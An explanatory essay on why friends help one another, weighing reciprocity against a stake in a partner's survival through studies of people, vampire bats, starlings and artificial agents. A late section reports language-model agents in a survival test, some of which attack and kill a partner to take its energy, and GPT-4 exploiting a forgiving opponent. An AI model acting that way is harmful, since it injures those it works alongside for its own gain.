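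Most friendships have less explicit rules than osotua, but helping is very common among friends. In a 2010 survey of ethnographic reports from 60 societies, the anthropologist Daniel Hruschka found that mutual aid was among the most frequently described features of friendship. Such reports often record what people say friends ought to do, so we cannot use them to determine how many friends actually help in a crisis.

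### How quickly do households return a favour?

Records of who did what and when can show whether people's help depends on recent favours. Hooper, De Deo and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Structure of a Traditional Amazonian Social Network*, collected such records in a village of the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane' families rely on one another during illness, but the researchers studied who invited whom to drink home-brewed manioc beer, which is easier to count. A drinking party provides food as well as company, and may help families keep up friendships that are useful in other ways.

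The village had 198 people in 35 families. For 16 weeks in 2007, the researchers interviewed each family about twice a week and recorded 502 cases of one family hosting another. On average, a given family hosted another given family about once every 108 days, but the visits were very unevenly spread, and 83% of the possible pairings had none.

Families hosted relatives and near neighbours more often than other people. They also tended to host those who hosted them, even when the researchers allowed for kinship and distance. If family B hosted family A one extra time every hundred days, A was about 22% more likely to host B on any given day. Hospitality therefore went in both directions, but the same pattern would appear if two families simply enjoyed each other's company and neither was repaying the other.

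Hooper and colleagues therefore tested whether a family that had been hosted by another was more likely than usual to host that family within the next three days. It was 2.4 times as likely, after allowing for the fact that some pairs of families hosted each other often throughout the study. Without this adjustment, it was about eight times as likely. The adjusted increase came from families who were unrelated or only distantly related, who were about three times as likely as usual to return the invitation within three days. Close relatives showed no detectable increase.

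Even a threefold increase leaves most invitations without a quick return. If B normally hosts A on 2% of days, tripling that to 6% raises the chance that B will host A at least once in the next three days from about 6% to 17%. Stable preferences between particular families explained most of the hosting, roughly as we would expect if people mainly look after relationships and pay only some attention to the latest favour.

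Yet people can reciprocate even when nobody seems to respond to the last favour. Suppose that two families each host the other five times a month, and that either would stop if the other did. As long as both continue, no invitation changes the chance of the next, so the method does not detect their reciprocity. Hooper and colleagues compare this to a society that has laws but no arrests because everyone obeys them. Families may also return beer with something the records do not include, such as help in the fields or support in a dispute.

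### Relatives, status and past generosity

In all these communities, the people who would be hardest to replace are likely to differ from others in several ways. The Shiwiar live in small communities and are closely related to most of the people they see every day. Kin selection can explain why a man nurses his brother through a snakebite, whether or not the brother is the only good hunter in the village. Parents will also have provided much of the care that Shiwiar children received, which can be explained without a theory of friendship.

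Help between relatives may also depend on what they do for each other. Ache households prefer to give food to households that contain a close relative. Kin selection could explain this preference, but relatives may also make better exchange partners, for example because they live nearby and know each other well. Allen-Arave (2008) concluded that reciprocity, not shared genes, sustained the preference.

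Status is harder still to separate from irreplaceability. Among the sick Ache, men under 35 received an average of 4.9 items of food and women over 35 received 2.3. Gurven and colleagues note that this matches the relative status of the two groups. Younger men might have received more because others depended on their hunting, because people wanted their goodwill, or because they had more friends of their own age. An excellent hunter may also have high status, many relatives and a long record of generosity, and a neighbour who brings him food could be responding to any of these.

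Changes in a village would help to separate these explanations. Hooper and colleagues suggest watching how newcomers establish relationships, because reciprocity may be easier to see before hospitality becomes routine. A newcomer could also reveal the effect of irreplaceability. Suppose a village has one healer, and a second, equally good one moves in. The first healer's relatives and past generosity have not changed, but she is now much easier to replace. If her neighbours bring her less food the next time she falls ill, and her standing in the village is the same, their earlier care probably depended partly on having no other healer.

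## Is help between long-term partners really free of reciprocity?

Maria may expect nothing from Ruth, but if someone recorded every favour between them for twenty years, the totals might be nearly equal. Help that seems to go unreturned could be reciprocated over years. This idea is older than Trivers's theory. Carter (2024), in *Modeling the evolution and formation of animal friendship*, quotes George Williams, who wrote in 1966 that selection favours helping others only if they occasionally help in return, but that neither side needs to be aware of this.

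Short studies cannot rule out slow repayment. Hooper and colleagues recorded Tsimane' hospitality for 16 weeks, so a favour repaid two years later would look unreturned in their data. The laboratory experiments on secret help are harder to explain as slow repayment, but they involved strangers and stakes of a few cents.

### A bond that keeps a loose account

*Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* shows how slow reciprocity could work. Leimar and Bshary simulated about 4,000 animals living in small groups. Each night, an animal that fails to find food can ask up to two companions for some of theirs. An average animal needs help about one night in ten. When an animal dies, a newcomer replaces it. The newcomer's parents can come from anywhere in the population, so kin selection cannot explain any help that evolves.

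In the model, helping benefits or harms an animal by changing its risk of death. An average animal that has found no food has about a 12% chance of dying that day, while one that has eaten has about a 0.35% chance. If the fed animal gives the hungry one 0.4 units of food, the hungry animal's risk falls to about 4% and the donor's rises to about 0.7%, so the recipient gains far more than the donor loses.

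Each gift strengthens the bond between the two animals, by an amount that depends on how strong the bond already is:

Increase in bond = α × u × (m − x)/(m − s)

Here u is the size of the gift, x the present strength of the bond, s its starting strength and m its maximum. The speed at which the animal forms attachments is α, which can evolve. In the simulations s is 1.25. If m is 2.25, α is 1.2 and each gift is 0.3 units, the first gift raises the bond by 0.36, to 1.61, the second by 0.23 and the third by 0.15. Leimar and Bshary adapted this rule from a standard model of how animals learn associations, such as the one between a bell and food. The donor's bond grows as well as the recipient's, so animals become attached to those they help.

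When a partner asks for food, the amount an animal gives depends partly on this bond. If the two have been together constantly, an animal with a bond of 1.25 gives 12% of its maximum, and one with a bond of 1.61 gives 71%. The amount also depends on a running balance, which is everything the animal has ever received from that partner minus everything it has given. With the values that Leimar and Bshary use to illustrate the rule, an average animal with a strong bond gives:

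| Balance with this partner | Share of the maximum gift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| −0.5 | 90% |
| −1 | 50% |
| −1.5 | 10% |
| −2 | 1% |

The maximum gift is about half a unit, so an animal hardly reacts when its partner falls one gift behind but gives almost nothing to a partner who is four gifts behind. This is much more forgiving than tit for tat, which stops after a single refusal. Sensitivity to the balance can also evolve, and an animal with zero sensitivity ignores the balance altogether.

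### What evolved, and what happened without the balance

In the main simulation, selection favoured animals that helped and paid attention to the balance of help given and received. Across partnerships, the total amounts given and received correlated at 0.77. Some correlation would arise anyway, because pairs that stay together for a long time build up large totals in both directions. Many partnerships were unequal because weaker animals went hungry more often and asked for more.

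Substantial helping evolved when animals had few companions, as in groups of 24 that split into subgroups of about four to rest, but it almost disappeared when all 24 rested together. The animals had evolved to be generous to newcomers straight away, which gave each of them many possible helpers but reduced the benefit of helping any one partner. When Leimar and Bshary instead made the animals wary of new partners, notable helping did evolve.

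They also tested whether depending on each other alone would make animals help. Animals in a group of two have nobody else to turn to, so each should have an especially strong interest in the other's survival. Substantial helping evolved in these groups when animals could respond to the balance, but very little evolved when the researchers fixed their sensitivity to it at zero.

This need not contradict the stake models, because they address a different question. Barclay begins with a partner who already cooperates and asks whether she is worth saving. In Leimar and Bshary's model, the cooperation itself has to evolve. If nobody responds to the balance, a stingy animal receives as much from its partner as a generous one does, so selection can reduce giving. As partners give less, there is less reason to keep them alive. In this model, a stake could not create much help, though it can make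 an existing source of help worth protecting.

The model also leaves out most of what might give an animal a stake in its partner. A partner provides only the chance of food, not warmth or warning of predators. Partners are also not especially hard to replace, because newcomers replace dead animals every 20 days. An animal that needs help one night in ten would typically go without it about once before a replacement arrived. Maria would lose far more if Ruth died, so the result does not show that stakes in general are too weak to support help.

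### Do vampire bats repay each other?

Leimar and Bshary based their model on vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed. Hammerstein explains in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* that a female who finds no blood two days running is at high risk of starving. Gerald Wilkinson described this food sharing in 1984. Mothers feeding their young accounted for 70% of the 110 donations he saw in the wild. In captivity, he created six situations in which a hungry bat could get blood from unrelated bats it had fed before. It did so in four, more than chance would predict.

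Hammerstein was not convinced, because Wilkinson had not tested whether a bat becomes less generous towards another that has refused to feed it. Bats might simply like some companions more than others, perhaps because of their smell. If two bats like each other, they will feed each other even if neither responds to what the other has done.

Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, kept 20 bats together and withheld food from one at a time, on 48 days over two years. How much one bat had received from another best predicted how much it gave to that bat, and was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Donors started the sharing more often than hungry bats did, so they were not just giving in to begging.

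The bats did not take strict turns. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013), a review of the evidence, reports only a weak correlation (0.28) between what a bat gave and what it had received from the same partner at the most recent donation, and this appeared only after accounting for how much the hungry bat received in total. A hungry bat typically had about four donors, and the exchange looked most balanced over long periods. Leimar and Bshary's model produces a similar pattern, but this is weaker support because they designed the model with bats in mind.

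Carter and Wilkinson then tested what happens when a usual donor cannot help, in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015). They withheld food from 14 females on six occasions and measured how much food these bats received from 28 possible donors. During one period, they prevented some past donors from giving. Females received less food when a past donor was unavailable than when another bat was, so companions were not fully interchangeable. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors left. These results fit the idea that companions are hard to replace, but they also suggest that bats protect themselves by having several friends as well as by looking after one.

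### How strangers become partners

If help depends on trust that a partner will return it, strangers should start with small favours. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, tested this by introducing females from two distant sites in Panama to each other. In each of 638 trials over 15 months, they withheld food from one bat and recorded which bats groomed and fed it.

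Bats that were strangers often groomed each other, which takes little from either bat, but they seldom shared blood. Among the adult females caught in the wild, grooming developed in 78% of the possible new relationships and food sharing in 16%. Bats groomed a future donor increasingly often until it first fed them, and then the rate levelled off. Among the new pairs of former strangers, 13 shared blood in both directions, compared with about five expected by chance.

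Bats also started sharing with strangers sooner when they had fewer alternatives. Where new sharing relationships formed, the first donation came after an average of 18 days when researchers housed strangers in pairs or groups of four, but 232 days when they housed everyone together. Tooby and Cosmides similarly suggested that a slight liking matters most to people with few other options. But a bat with no other companions also has more to gain from starting an exchange, so reciprocity can explain the faster sharing equally well.

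These bats were more cautious than the simulated animals in Leimar and Bshary's model, which gave newcomers nearly the maximum at once. Caution is worthwhile only if some individuals take food and move on to exploit others, and such cheats may have been too rare in the model. The experiment is good evidence that a history of friendly contact makes bats more willing to help, but not that they would stop helping a partner who stopped helping them. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly shown this in a stable, long-term bond.

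### Favours that take 272 days to come back

The best evidence that field studies can miss reciprocity comes from superb starlings in Kenya, which feed and guard the young of other birds in their group. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 observations of 563 helpers at 410 nests over 20 years and 40 breeding seasons.

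The starlings helped relatives more than non-relatives, but even birds living in the group where they hatched gave more than half of their observed help to non-relatives. They also favoured particular non-relatives. A larger group benefits everyone in it, but that shared benefit would not explain why a bird repeatedly helps one unrelated neighbour and not another.

Many birds alternated between breeding and helping, so a former helper could later receive help from a bird it had assisted. The researchers could have observed such returns in 528 pairs and saw them in 142. The average delay was 272 days, or about two breeding seasons. After allowing for kinship, helping rates were 2.7 times as high in reciprocating pairs as in others. This pattern came mainly from birds that had joined from other groups.

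The researchers could detect a preference for relatives after three seasons of data, but they needed at least 27 seasons to detect reciprocity. Someone who had watched the birds for ten years would have concluded that they favoured kin, but would have found no good evidence of reciprocity. Studies of human friends could easily miss reciprocity for the same reason, since humans live longer and can return a favour in many more ways.

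Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if each had helped the other at any time, so two starlings that simply preferred each other would also count. To show that one bird's help *causes* the other's, researchers would have to change what one of them does. The theory of slow reciprocity also risks becoming impossible to refute, because almost any friendship will include some returned favour if the return can come at any time and in any form.

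### Cooperation without counting

A starling probably doesn't remember exactly how much help it received 272 days ago. People could keep such records, but they usually dislike doing so with friends. If nobody is counting, it is unclear what stops friends from exploiting one another. Silk (2003), in *Cooperation without counting*, called this the puzzle of friendship.

Long delays also make reciprocity harder to learn. Hammerstein describes experiments in which blue jays received an immediate reward for refusing to cooperate and a slightly delayed one for cooperating. The jays did not learn to keep cooperating, but they did learn when all rewards built up in a transparent box before they could eat them, so that neither choice let them eat sooner.

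One suggestion is that animals do not need to keep count of help, because they choose partners by something the two have in common. If A helps B because they are the same age, B will tend to help A for the same reason. Biologists call this symmetry-based reciprocity, although neither animal is responding to the other's help. Campennì and Schino (2016), in *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, tested this idea in simulations of 50 agents. Each agent had a random number between 0 and 1 and helped whichever available agent had the number closest to its own. In another version, each agent helped whichever one was nearest in space.

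The agents' behaviour looked much like friendship. Some pairs helped each other often and others hardly ever, and agents gave more to those who gave more to them. So a correlation between help given and received, like those in the bats and starlings, does not prove that individuals are repaying help.

But when Campennì and Schino let the agents reproduce according to how well they had done, selfish agents, which never helped, always won. This happened even when 45 of the 50 agents began as helpers and each act of help gave the recipient 50 times what the helper gave up. A selfish agent could also have a number close to another agent's, and so receive help without giving any.

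Campennì and Schino point out that simulations cannot cover every case, and that they considered only help that left the helper worse off on balance. Their agents also gained nothing from keeping one another alive or nearby, because none could die or leave before the end of a generation. The result is therefore evidence against similarity as a complete explanation, but not against the idea that friends with similar interests benefit from keeping each other alive.

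Campennì and Schino think emotions are a better explanation in animals with stable relationships. If Ruth is kind to Maria, Maria becomes fonder of her, and the fondness lasts after Maria has forgotten most of the kind acts. Her feelings then serve as a rough record, so she doesn't have to count anything. The fondness can still be sincere, because it need not aim at the kindness that caused it. The bonds in Leimar and Bshary's model are similar, but their animals also respond to a running balance. Real animals would need some memory or feeling to track that balance, perhaps a growing resentment towards partners who take too much. Cheney (2011), in *Extent and limits of cooperation in animals*, thought it unclear whether animals keep track of favours at all.

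### Saving a friend can preserve both kinds of benefit

Carter argues that reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity are strict alternatives only if we define reciprocity so that the helper has no stake in the recipient. In *New paper*, a summary of the argument, Carter compares choosing between the two explanations to choosing between nature and nurture.

The earlier crisis example shows how one act of help can preserve both a friend's favours and the benefits of her company. The friendship was worth 40 units to Maria, and nursing Ruth raised its chance of continuing from 0.35 to 0.95. Suppose half of the 40 units comes from Ruth's favours and half from her company. Suppose also that if Ruth recovered without Maria's help, she would still be good company but would do Maria no more favours.

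| What Maria preserves by helping | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's company | 0.6 × 20 | 12 |
| Ruth's ability to do favours | 0.6 × 20 | 12 |
| Ruth's willingness to do favours | 0.35 × 20 | 7 |

Only the last 7 units depend on Ruth knowing that Maria helped. If Maria helps secretly and Ruth does not resent Maria's apparent absence, Maria still gains 24 units, including 12 from the exchange of favours. Secret help can therefore be free of reciprocity even when the friends exchange favours at other times.

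Carter would plot relationships on two axes, the helper's responsiveness to the partner and the helper's stake. Carter expects most long-term relationships to have some of both, and thinks that helpers who make larger sacrifices may need to respond more to what they get in return. This is a sensible way to describe friendship, but it explains little until researchers can measure both quantities, which Carter accepts will often be hard to estimate.

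### What would tell the accounts apart?

Researchers could find out more by changing one part of a relationship while leaving the rest alone. The two explanations predict different reactions to what a helper discovers about her partner:

| What the helper discovers | If she helps to get a response | If she helps because of her stake |
|---|---|---|
| The partner will never know about the help | Helps less | Helps as much |
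| The partner can no longer do favours but is as good company as ever | Helps less | Keeps helping if she values the company enough |
| The partner will repay her and then leave for good | Helps as much | Helps less |

The first test is the clearest, because a partner can't reward or punish help that she can't detect. However, a person whose affection evolved through reciprocity might also help without checking whether anyone will know, so a single act of secret help would not settle the question. Testing whether secret help rises and falls with the helper's stake would be more informative. Pleasant and Barclay found signs of this between strangers, but nobody has tested it with old friends and large sacrifices.

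The second test is whether people treat a partner who cannot help differently from one who will not. *You can't help me or you won't?* (2014) asks how a bat should treat a companion that never feeds it, compared with an equally related one that always does. The companion might be refusing, always hungry itself, or never around. The post concludes that the bat should invest less in the companion in all three cases, although it might be less forgiving of a refusal. Ruth is like the companion that is always hungry. If people stay with friends who cannot help but leave those who will not, they are probably responding to how much their friends care about them, and not just to what they receive.

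Bats cannot easily feed each other in secret, so researchers would have to prevent repayment instead. They could prevent one bat from ever feeding a particular partner, let the two keep grooming and roosting together, and see whether the partner gradually gave it less. Earl and colleagues suggest using recorded calls to make starlings seem present when they are unable to help. Researchers have already used recordings to make individual dwarf mongooses seem more watchful for predators, and their companions groomed them more later that day. A similar test of slow reciprocity would need to last much longer, because if bats take as long as starlings to return a favour, an experiment of a few months could end before either partner had reason to notice a missing repayment.

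## Have artificial agents evolved or learned to care for lasting partners?

Biologists cannot easily stop a starling from returning a favour, but researchers who build artificial agents can decide what each agent remembers, whom it meets and whether its partner can die. They can also breed a population for thousands of generations and see what evolves. To test whether a stake in a partner can produce care, researchers would need to give agents lasting partners they could lose and chances to help those partners unnoticed. Most experiments so far have been about cooperation in general and lack at least one of these features.

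### Robots that never evolved to return a favour

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of small wheeled robots collecting food. A robot sometimes got stuck and took 2,000 time steps on average to free itself, or a fifth as long if its partner came close and stayed there. Robots were therefore stuck about half the time without help, and would have been stuck only a sixth of the time with immediate help. Helping took time away from eating, and robots that ate more had more offspring.

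The robots evolved to help when each one's partner was its clone, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When partners were unrelated, the robots evolved to avoid a stuck partner, because it was hard to get free after bumping into one.

André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them. Each pair stayed together throughout a trial, so returning help should have been easy, but reciprocity did not evolve in any of 10 simulations of 2,000 generations each. They also bred a reciprocating robot by selecting robots that helped only when their memory showed that their partner had been helpful. When they added about one of these robots to the population in each generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations.

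So reciprocity could survive once established but could not get started. At least 15 mutations separated a selfish robot from an efficient reciprocator, and the early mutants were bad at helping. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat, and others collided with their partner and could not get away. Selection could not gradually improve them, because returning favours is an advantage only when enough others do it too.

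Giving the robots a stake in each other's freedom might avoid this problem. They gained nothing from a partner's freedom except the chance of help in return. If it took two robots to move each piece of food, even a clumsy helper could benefit from freeing its partner, whether or not the partner ever returned the favour, and selection could improve the helping step by step. André and Nolfi make a related suggestion, that reciprocity is more likely to evolve where some cooperation already exists for selfish reasons, but they did not test it.

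### Rewards that evolve while agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Over many attempts, it adjusts itself to choose the actions that bring the most reward.

Usually the researcher decides what the program finds rewarding. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let part of the reward evolve, much as preferences do in the economists' models. Their agents tried to maximise

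total reward = own reward from the game + social reward.

A small neural network calculated an agent's social reward from how well each player was doing. Agents quickly learned how to behave during their games, while the network changed slowly, through copying and mutation. An agent whose network rewarded it for other players' success would learn to help them.

Five agents at a time, from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, they gathered apples that grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean the water supply, which earned the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only where players had left others nearby, so greedy picking soon ruined the orchard. The results depended on who played together and on how the social reward evolved:

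| How researchers formed the groups | Social reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | Cooperation failed |
| By similar cooperativeness | None | Cooperation failed |
| At random | Each agent had its own network | No better in Cleanup, slightly better in Harvest |
| By similar cooperativeness | Each agent had its own network | High cooperation |
| At random | All five players had the same network | High cooperation |

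With random groups and separate networks, selection mostly favoured selfish rewards. Sorting solved this by ensuring that cooperators met other cooperators, which is the requirement for altruism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In the last arrangement, selection favoured networks according to the group's total earnings. Every act of help then benefited a player with the same network, much as the robots' help did when their partners were clones.

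In Cleanup, the shared networks evolved simply to make other players' success rewarding. This resembles an altruistic motive, and it came from selection, not from the researchers' instructions. But it has little to do with friendship, because Wang and colleagues drew a new group for every game. No agent had a lasting partner to lose, and a network gained nothing by favouring one player over another.

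### Learning to choose a good partner

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) kept the rewards selfish but let agents choose their partners. In every round, each agent chose another to play a prisoner's dilemma with, knowing only what each of the others had done in its last game. The chosen agent could not refuse.

The agents learned to defect when they were paired at random. When they could choose their partners, they also defected at first, and then learned to seek out cooperators and exploit them. Cooperators therefore played more often, which made cooperation more rewarding, and agents gradually learned to retaliate against defectors. After about 15,000 training episodes, most were playing something like tit for tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

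Retaliating against a defector made an agent look like a defector itself to the next agent choosing a partner, since agents could see only a potential partner's last move. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most at one stage, but they depended on others to keep defectors in check.

This supports the view that partner choice encourages visible cooperation. It cannot test Barclay's prediction that choice discourages hidden help, because every agent's last move was public. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) examines learning agents that stay or leave by a fixed rule, such as staying only if both cooperated. There too, agents cannot protect a partner from an accident that would end the partnership.

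### Building the motive in

Other researchers have rewarded agents for helping from the start. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helper agents to assist a leader whose goal they did not know. They rewarded each helper for increasing the choices available to the leader. This resembles what Tooby and Cosmides called agency altruism, in which the helper supports another's ability to pursue their own aims.

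The simplest measure of choice is the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. Another is entropy, which also accounts for how likely each possibility is. If the leader is equally likely to move in any of four directions, the entropy of its next move is 2 bits. If it can move in only one direction, the entropy is zero.

In one test, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the leader could reach an apple. In another, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers that looked only a short way ahead sometimes kept the leader from the apple by blocking the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside the corridor.

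In the most relevant test, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield a leader from its pursuers. The leader could not see the helpers and had stopped learning, so it could not repay them. When the researchers rewarded the helpers for giving the leader more choices, the pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this was because captures are occasional, while the leader's range of choices gives the helpers constant feedback. The helpers expected no repayment from the leader, but they helped because the researchers rewarded them for it and had no other stake in the leader.

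A different approach links an agent's own condition to its partner's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents to keep themselves in good condition. Agents that could only observe a partner's distress did not learn to help. Agents learned to help only when the partner's distress also worsened their own condition, as in the earlier simulations of *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024).

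In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) obtained a similar result with an agent that planned ahead. In a one-step test, the agent switched from eating its food to passing it on when the link's strength reached about 0.91. In a longer test, it fetched food and carried it to its partner, but stopped helping if Sanyal removed the link or shuffled the partners. When the agents used up energy faster, even linked agents did not reliably rescue their partners.

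Such agents help even if no one notices, but they do it to improve their own condition, like someone who looks after a friend only to avoid feeling guilty. If an agent could cut the link, it would have as much reason to do so as to feed its partner. Sanyal does not claim that the agent is altruistic.

### What language models copy from people

Large language models learn from human writing, including stories about loyal friends and explanations of tit for tat, so a model that cooperates may be imitating people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced the overall patterns of human cooperation, even without instructions to play particular characters. This makes the models useful for predicting what people will do, but their cooperation is poor evidence that selection or learning would produce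 cooperation in agents that had never read about it.

A language model can cooperate as much as a person does without favouring lasting partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several small open-source models. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than when their partners kept changing. Most of the models either cooperated a great deal in both conditions or cooperated more when their partners changed.

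Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had several models play ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got nothing. One of GPT-4's opponents was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, so it earned 90 points and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the first defection and kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and the program 82.

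Standard game theory recommends defecting in every round when both players know which round is the last. But GPT-4 also did not change its play when the researchers varied the chance of another round. With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns more than constant defection whenever that chance is above 0.4, so a player concerned with future returns should have responded to it. GPT-4 did begin to forgive when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

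*CoopEval* (2026), a comparison that included models later than GPT-4, also found that cooperation in repeated games hardly depended on the chance of future rounds. Contracts were more effective. When models could propose binding agreements, one well-designed proposal was often enough to get all of them to cooperate. Such agreements are closer to Frank's example of a lease than to love, because an agent bound by a contract need not care about its partner.

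Language models also differ in how they treat partners. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds differences between companies' models and between generations of models. The wording of the prompt may matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether their results hold under changes that ought to be irrelevant. Its tests keep the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma fixed and vary how the prompt describes the player, the game and the record of earlier rounds.

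### Can selection make language models more generous?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language models play a donation game for ten generations. In each generation, 12 agents started with 10 units each and took turns to give, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. The donor could see how much the recipient had given last time and a little of the history behind that decision. No two agents met more than once, so direct reciprocity was impossible and a good reputation was the only way to benefit from giving. The richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

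Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs. Average donations started at 50% to 54% in those three runs, and at 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five runs.

Selection may not be the main reason for this. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies a little kinder when rewriting them, generosity will rise over the generations even if generous agents have no advantage.

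Vallinder and Hughes had no comparison group to check whether selection caused the change they saw. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their agents did arithmetic, and new agents received altered copies of successful agents' instructions. When wrong answers could bankrupt an agent, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the comparison group, the researchers removed agents at random, so accuracy brought no advantage, yet it still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but without the comparison group they might have credited selection with all of the improvement in the first group.

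In both studies, only the written instructions or strategies evolved, while the underlying model stayed the same. Vallinder and Hughes also told every agent that its goal was to end up with as many units as possible. The Claude agents may have found better ways to pursue that goal together, but this does not show that they came to care about one another.

### What agents do when a partner can die

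In Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, agents use up energy at every step and die when they have none left. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Each could share its energy with the other, or kill the other and take what it had. The researchers ran the test with a neutral prompt and again with one that described the situation as a game:

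| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in a "game" | Shared in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

The differences between models are large, but the percentages appear to come from only six trials each. The agents also had no history together and no future in which they could be useful to each other. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy, it did not do so because it had a stake in its partner. GPT-4o's attacks also do not show how it would treat a partner who had helped it for years.

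*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes groups of five agents that share a fishery, can starve, and can pass laws, including laws that expel a member. When there were not enough fish for everyone, agents readily drafted expulsion laws but almost never passed them. Their willingness to sacrifice themselves or others depended on how scarce food was and on a single sentence in the prompt. They were much less willing to expel anyone when the group had savings. A member's death leaves more fish for the rest, so each agent may have a negative stake in the others' survival. Agents also vote on whether to expel someone, so the decision cannot be secret.

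### The experiment that is missing

The main studies differ in the features that matter for a theory of stakes:

| Study | Did help depend on being observed? | Could a partner be replaced? | Could a partner be lost for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| André and Nolfi | Reciprocal help did | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Only when researchers sorted agents by their record | Yes, after every game | No |
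| Anastassacos and colleagues | Yes | Yes, every round | No |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Akata and colleagues | Not tested, as all moves were visible | No | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Yes, every round | Only between generations |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Not tested | Not in the two-agent test | Yes |

None of these studies lets an agent secretly protect a partner who brings it lasting benefits and whom it could lose. Pleasant and Barclay have tested this with people, and a similar experiment with artificial agents could use the numbers from the earlier crisis example. When an accident endangered one agent, its partner could secretly give up 12 units to rescue it.

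As before, the rescue is worth 24 units if the endangered agent is irreplaceable, but only 4.8 if an equally good replacement is 80% likely. Agents that respond to their stake should carry out the rescue in the first case but not the second, while agents that respond only to reciprocity or reputation should do so only when others will find out. The agents should start with no knowledge of human writing, so that they cannot copy human loyalty. As in the arithmetic market, a comparison group with random survival would show what changes without selection. Researchers could also run the game with language models, but they would have to vary the wording and could not rule out imitation.

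Learning alone might not produce the rescue, because learning agents usually give less weight to later rewards than to immediate ones. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, an irreplaceable partner is worth about 14 units instead of 40 and the rescue is worth about 8, so the agent will not give up 12 units for it. The agent would still earn more over its lifetime if it did. If agents' rewards could evolve, as they did in Cleanup, selection could correct this by making the partner's safety rewarding in itself. Agents with such a reward would then outcompete those that only estimated their own future gains.

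To find out what the successful agents wanted, the researchers could let them rescue a partner that would then leave for good and play with somebody else. They would have to look at the agents' first few choices, before the agents could learn that these rescues brought them nothing. An agent that gave something up to rescue its partner might be acting out of habit, so the researchers could also put the partner in a new kind of danger that called for a different action. The old habit wouldn't help the partner then, but an agent that wanted its partner to be safe would have a reason to look for another way to help.

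## What do these accounts imply for an AI that keeps relationships over time?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

The theory of stakes is about living partners, and Barclay's model does not discuss AI, so we have to check whether its conditions hold for an AI. One difference is that a third party is involved, the company that runs the AI. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that this company decides how an AI companion behaves and can change that behaviour at any time. The company is also the one that profits when the user stays.

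### Wanting someone to stay is not the same as caring for them

A helper with a stake in a partner has reason to keep her available, but not to promote everything that is good for her. Between friends these goals usually overlap, because Ruth has to be reasonably well to be good company. When a company sells companionship, what keeps a customer available can differ from what is good for her.

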